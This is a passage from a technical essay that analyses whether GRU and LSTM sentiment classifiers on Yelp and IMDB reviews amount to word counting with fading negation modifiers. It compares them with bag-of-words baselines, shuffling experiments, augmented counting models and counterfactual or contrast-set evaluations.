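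The network accuracies for Yelp are identical in the two studies, so they probably come from the same trained networks. The IMDB accuracies all differ. The LSTM went from 1.6 points behind the word count to 2.1 points ahead of it, presumably because the researchers trained or selected their networks differently. So although the 2019 networks were no more accurate than a word count on IMDB, this doesn't show that counting is the best one can do on film reviews.

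Other comparisons vary just as much. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports 87.2% for an LSTM on the Stanford treebank and 83.2% for a bag-of-words model, a gap of four points instead of half a point. The LSTM started from word vectors pretrained on other text, which may have helped. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) compares a bag-of-words model with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, on six collections of single sentences. The bag-of-words model was more accurate on four.

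The bag-of-words model also learns its weights separately from the GRU, so its 93.57% accuracy on Yelp may differ from that of the GRU's own count. To measure the accuracy of the GRU's count, one could weight each word by its lasting effect in the GRU and add up these weights over each review.

### Shuffling the words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested how much their networks rely on word order by shuffling the words of each test review. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points for the gated networks and hardly at all for the vanilla RNN. The researchers take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the best networks do more than count.

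The accuracy lost to shuffling is a poor measure of what word order contributes, because the GRU fell to about 92%, below the 93.57% of a model with no access to word order. Shuffling not only removes information but also puts modifiers next to the wrong words, and the GRU processes them as if they belonged there.

If "great" is worth +1, "bad" is worth −1 and "not" reverses the value of the next "great" or "bad", the correct total for "Great food, great staff, not bad value" is +3. A plain word count, which ignores "not", gives +1, which is too low but still positive. If shuffling turns the review into "bad great food not great staff value", a network that applies "not" to the second "great" gets −1 and labels the review "negative".

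Removing the modifier subspace caused a similar loss without moving any words, so misplaced modifiers are probably not the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the GRU learned its word weights while it could also process modifiers. A bag-of-words model can partly make up for ignoring negation by giving "not" a negative weight, because the word often occurs in complaints. Such a weight helps the GRU less, so its count may be worse than that of a model trained only to count.

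Shuffling the words before training avoids both problems, because the network can then learn the best weights for shuffled text. In *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018), Shen, Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on shuffled Yelp reviews. It reached 93.49% accuracy, compared with 95.11% after training on normal text. The loss is 1.6 points instead of four, which leaves the LSTM almost exactly as accurate as the word count.

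### Adding modifiers to a word count

If the GRU is more accurate because it handles modifiers and gives extra weight to the two ends of a review, adding these abilities to a word count should close the gap. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built several models to test this, borrowing the form of their bilinear description of the GRU. With modifiers included, the score is

score = b + Σ_t [β(x_t) + a(t) γ(x_t)]

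Here β(x_t) is the ordinary weight of the word at position t, γ(x_t) is a second weight that counts only near a modifier, and a(t) measures how strongly earlier modifiers still act:

a(t) = Σ_m α_m e^(−(t − s_m)/τ_m)

The sum runs over the modifiers read so far, where modifier m has position s_m, strength α_m and time constant τ_m. The model learns a strength and a time constant for each of 400 modifier words, and its only hidden state is the fading effects of these modifiers.

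In the simplest version, γ equals β, so a modifier multiplies the weights of all later words by the same factor, 1 + a(t). If that factor is negative, "not excellent" scores lower than "not good", as it does under the reversal rule. The more flexible version learns γ separately, so "not" can shift a word's value as well as rescale it.

The researchers imitated the GRU's position effects by placing an artificial modifier at each end of a review. The one at the beginning acts on the words after it, and the one at the end acts on the words before it. Again, one version reuses the ordinary word weights and another learns separate ones.

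The gap in this table is the difference in accuracy between the word-count model and the best network, which is the GRU on Yelp and the LSTM on IMDB. The extra parameter counts assume the Yelp vocabulary of 90,000 words.

| Added to the word count | Extra parameters | Yelp | Share of gap | IMDB | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 93.57% | 0% | 89.47% | 0% |
| Position effects, shared weights | 4 | 93.99% | 19% | 89.57% | 5% |
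| Position effects, own weights | 180,004 | 94.37% | 35% | 89.60% | 6% |
| Modifiers, shared weights | 800 | 94.76% | 52% | 89.90% | 20% |
| Modifiers, own weights | 270,800 | 95.40% | 81% | 90.68% | 57% |
| Modifiers and position effects, own weights | 450,804 | 95.63% | 91% | 90.75% | 60% |

The most persuasive result is that the model with shared weights for modifiers closes 52% of the gap on Yelp. It adds only 800 numbers, two for each modifier, to the 90,000 word weights.

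Another 270,000 weights raise the share to 81%. There are three for each word in the vocabulary, because three terms had captured 98% of the variation in the GRU's input Jacobian. But in the published formula all three weights for a word have the same multiplier, a(t), so only their sum, the γ in the formula above, matters. One extra weight per word would give the model the same range of possible scores, so the model's success doesn't show that three kinds of modification are necessary.

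The extra weights could also fit patterns unrelated to modification. With 400 modifier words, some trace of a modifier may be present for much of a review, and γ can then adjust the weight of almost any word. Repeating the test with 400 other common words as the "modifiers" would show how much of the gain comes from this flexibility.

Researchers had tried adding negation to word counts long before. *Thumbs up?* describes a method that tags every word between a negator and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" gets its own weight. Leaving out the tags lowered accuracy only slightly on average. That study used just 1,400 film reviews, and many of the tagged words were probably too rare for the classifier to learn useful weights.

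### Why the shares do not add up

On Yelp, adding modifiers alone closes 81% of the gap, and adding position effects alone closes 35%. Adding both closes 91%, less than the 116% sum, because the two additions correct some of the same errors.

Suppose the plain word count gives a positive review a score of −0.3. Handling "not bad" correctly would add 0.8, and giving more weight to a favourable last sentence would add 0.5. Either change makes the score positive, so each corrects the label when tested alone. Making both changes improves accuracy on this review no more than making one.

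How much of the gap each addition closes depends on which is added first, so neither has a single correct percentage. Modifiers close 81% of the gap when added to the plain word count, but only 56% when position effects are already included. Position effects close 35% on their own and 10% when added after modifiers. Modifiers close more of the gap in either order.

The last 9% of the gap is 0.21 points, or about 84 of 40,000 reviews. This is only about 1.5 times the standard error if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The full model may therefore be as accurate as the GRU, and another training run of either could reverse their order.

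The IMDB results are less favourable. The full model closes 60% of the gap to the LSTM, and the remaining 0.84 points amount to about 210 of the 25,000 test reviews. Modifiers with shared weights, which were very effective on Yelp, close only 20% of the gap. The LSTM therefore seems to use something in film reviews that this account doesn't include. This LSTM is probably not the IMDB network in which the 2019 study found a line attractor, since that one was nearly five points less accurate.

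The choice of the LSTM as the target also matters, because the IMDB GRU's lead over the word count is too small for a share of it to mean anything. That GRU is only 0.16 points more accurate than the word count, and the full model beats the GRU by more than a point.

### Matching accuracy and matching decisions

Even a model that closed the whole gap might work quite differently from the GRU. Shen and colleagues list the Yelp accuracies of several models that have neither a recurrent hidden state nor fading modifiers:

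| Model | How it combines the words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | averages word vectors | 93.8% |
| fastText with bigrams | also uses pairs of adjacent words | 95.7% |
| SWEM-max | keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all words | 93.25% |
| SWEM-hier | averages within short windows, then keeps the largest values | 95.81% |

FastText with bigrams is slightly more accurate than the full modifier model, even though it can connect "not" only with the word right next to it. SWEM-hier has practically the same accuracy as the GRU without keeping a running total. SWEM-max doesn't count words, because repeating a word doesn't change a maximum, yet its accuracy is within about a third of a point of the word-count model's.

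We can't infer how a classifier works from an accuracy of 93% or 96% on Yelp. Counting with fading modifiers is enough for the augmented models to roughly match the GRU's accuracy, much as the linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 points of the LSTM. Evidence that the GRU itself counts this way has to come from its hidden state.

A stricter test would compare the labels the two models give each review, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report only the accuracies. The full model mislabels 4.37% of the Yelp test reviews and the GRU mislabels 4.16%. The two models could therefore disagree on anywhere from 0.21% of the reviews (about 84), if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 8.53% (about 3,400), if they share no errors.

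The most informative reviews are those on which the GRU and the plain word count disagree. Suppose there are 1,500 of these, and the GRU is right about 1,204 and the word count about the other 296, which would give the observed difference in accuracy. A good description of the GRU should reproduce its labels on all 1,500, including the 296 it gets wrong. A model that labeled every review correctly would be more accurate than the GRU, but it would be a worse explanation of the GRU because it would disagree with it on those 296.

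Comparing the scores as well as the labels would reveal still more. "Extremely awesome" and "awesome" normally get the same label, so a model that gives "extremely" no weight in such phrases could still match the GRU's label every time.

### Reviews edited to reverse the label

Two classifiers with similar accuracy can respond very differently to small changes in a text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Some edits added qualifiers or sarcasm, while others replaced opinion words or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". The researchers trained several classifiers on about 19,000 unedited reviews and tested them on 488 originals and their edited versions:

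| Classifier | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT, pretrained on a large body of text | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The word-count classifier was 1.5 points more accurate than the LSTM on the original reviews but 7.1 points less accurate on the edited ones. With only two possible labels, the classifiers disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so they must disagree on at least 35 of the 488 edited reviews. Results on the ordinary test set did not indicate that the LSTM would do better on the edited reviews.

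Word weights alone can explain much of the difficulty of the edited reviews, so the LSTM's advantage need not come from handling negation, and its low score need not reflect a failure to understand word order. The bag-of-words model gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror", "script" and "minutes" negative ones. Suppose the opinion words in a positive review contribute +1.5 and incidental words such as "romantic" contribute +1. If the edits lower the opinion words' contribution to −0.5 and leave the incidental words alone, the total is still +0.5 and the model still predicts a positive label. A network that adds up the same kind of evidence along a line would make the same mistake.

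Retraining supports this explanation. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and their edited versions, the word count labelled 87.3% of the edited test reviews correctly and the LSTM 92.0%. A word count with suitable weights can therefore classify most of the edited reviews correctly. Part of the improvement may come from the editors' writing habits, since a bag-of-words classifier could distinguish edited reviews from originals 67% of the time.

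The result carries over only partly to the networks with line attractors. Kaushik and colleagues' LSTM reads each review in both directions and classifies it from the largest value each unit reaches, so it doesn't have to keep a total until the last word.

Barnes and colleagues collected 836 sentences that all four of their classifiers got wrong, and found negation in 97 of them. The classifiers included the word count, the bidirectional LSTM and BERT. Among sentences that contained a negator, the negator did not apply to the words that expressed the opinion in 80% of those classified correctly, compared with only 25% of those classified incorrectly. They suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negation.

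That conclusion may be too strong for the gated networks, which do respond to "not awesome". The comparison also favours that conclusion, because the collection includes only sentences that the word count also got wrong, and a word count is especially likely to fail when negation matters. But the 80% helps explain why counting does so well on ordinary text, where a classifier can often ignore "not" and still choose the right label.

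Barnes and colleagues also measured the distance between the negator and the opinion word. It averaged 2.7 words in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 in the correctly classified ones, so distance doesn't explain the errors. At such short distances, the GRU's modifier components would still be fairly strong. Testing where its negation fails would require sentences with much longer distances, and ordinary test sets may contain too few of these to affect accuracy.

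Contrast sets are a way to build such a test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples, usually changing the correct label. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while human accuracy barely changed. BERT got both the original and every changed version right in 77.8% of cases, a measure they call consistency. They did not test a recurrent sentiment network.

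One could test the Yelp GRU on pairs of reviews that differ only in a negator, varying the number of words between the negator and the opinion word. Because the effects of modifiers fade, consistency should be high at one or two words and much lower by about five. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets like these can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has the ability being tested. Still, a decline at the predicted distance would be better evidence for this mechanism than another match in overall accuracy, because fastText with bigrams should fail as soon as a single word separates the negator from the opinion word.
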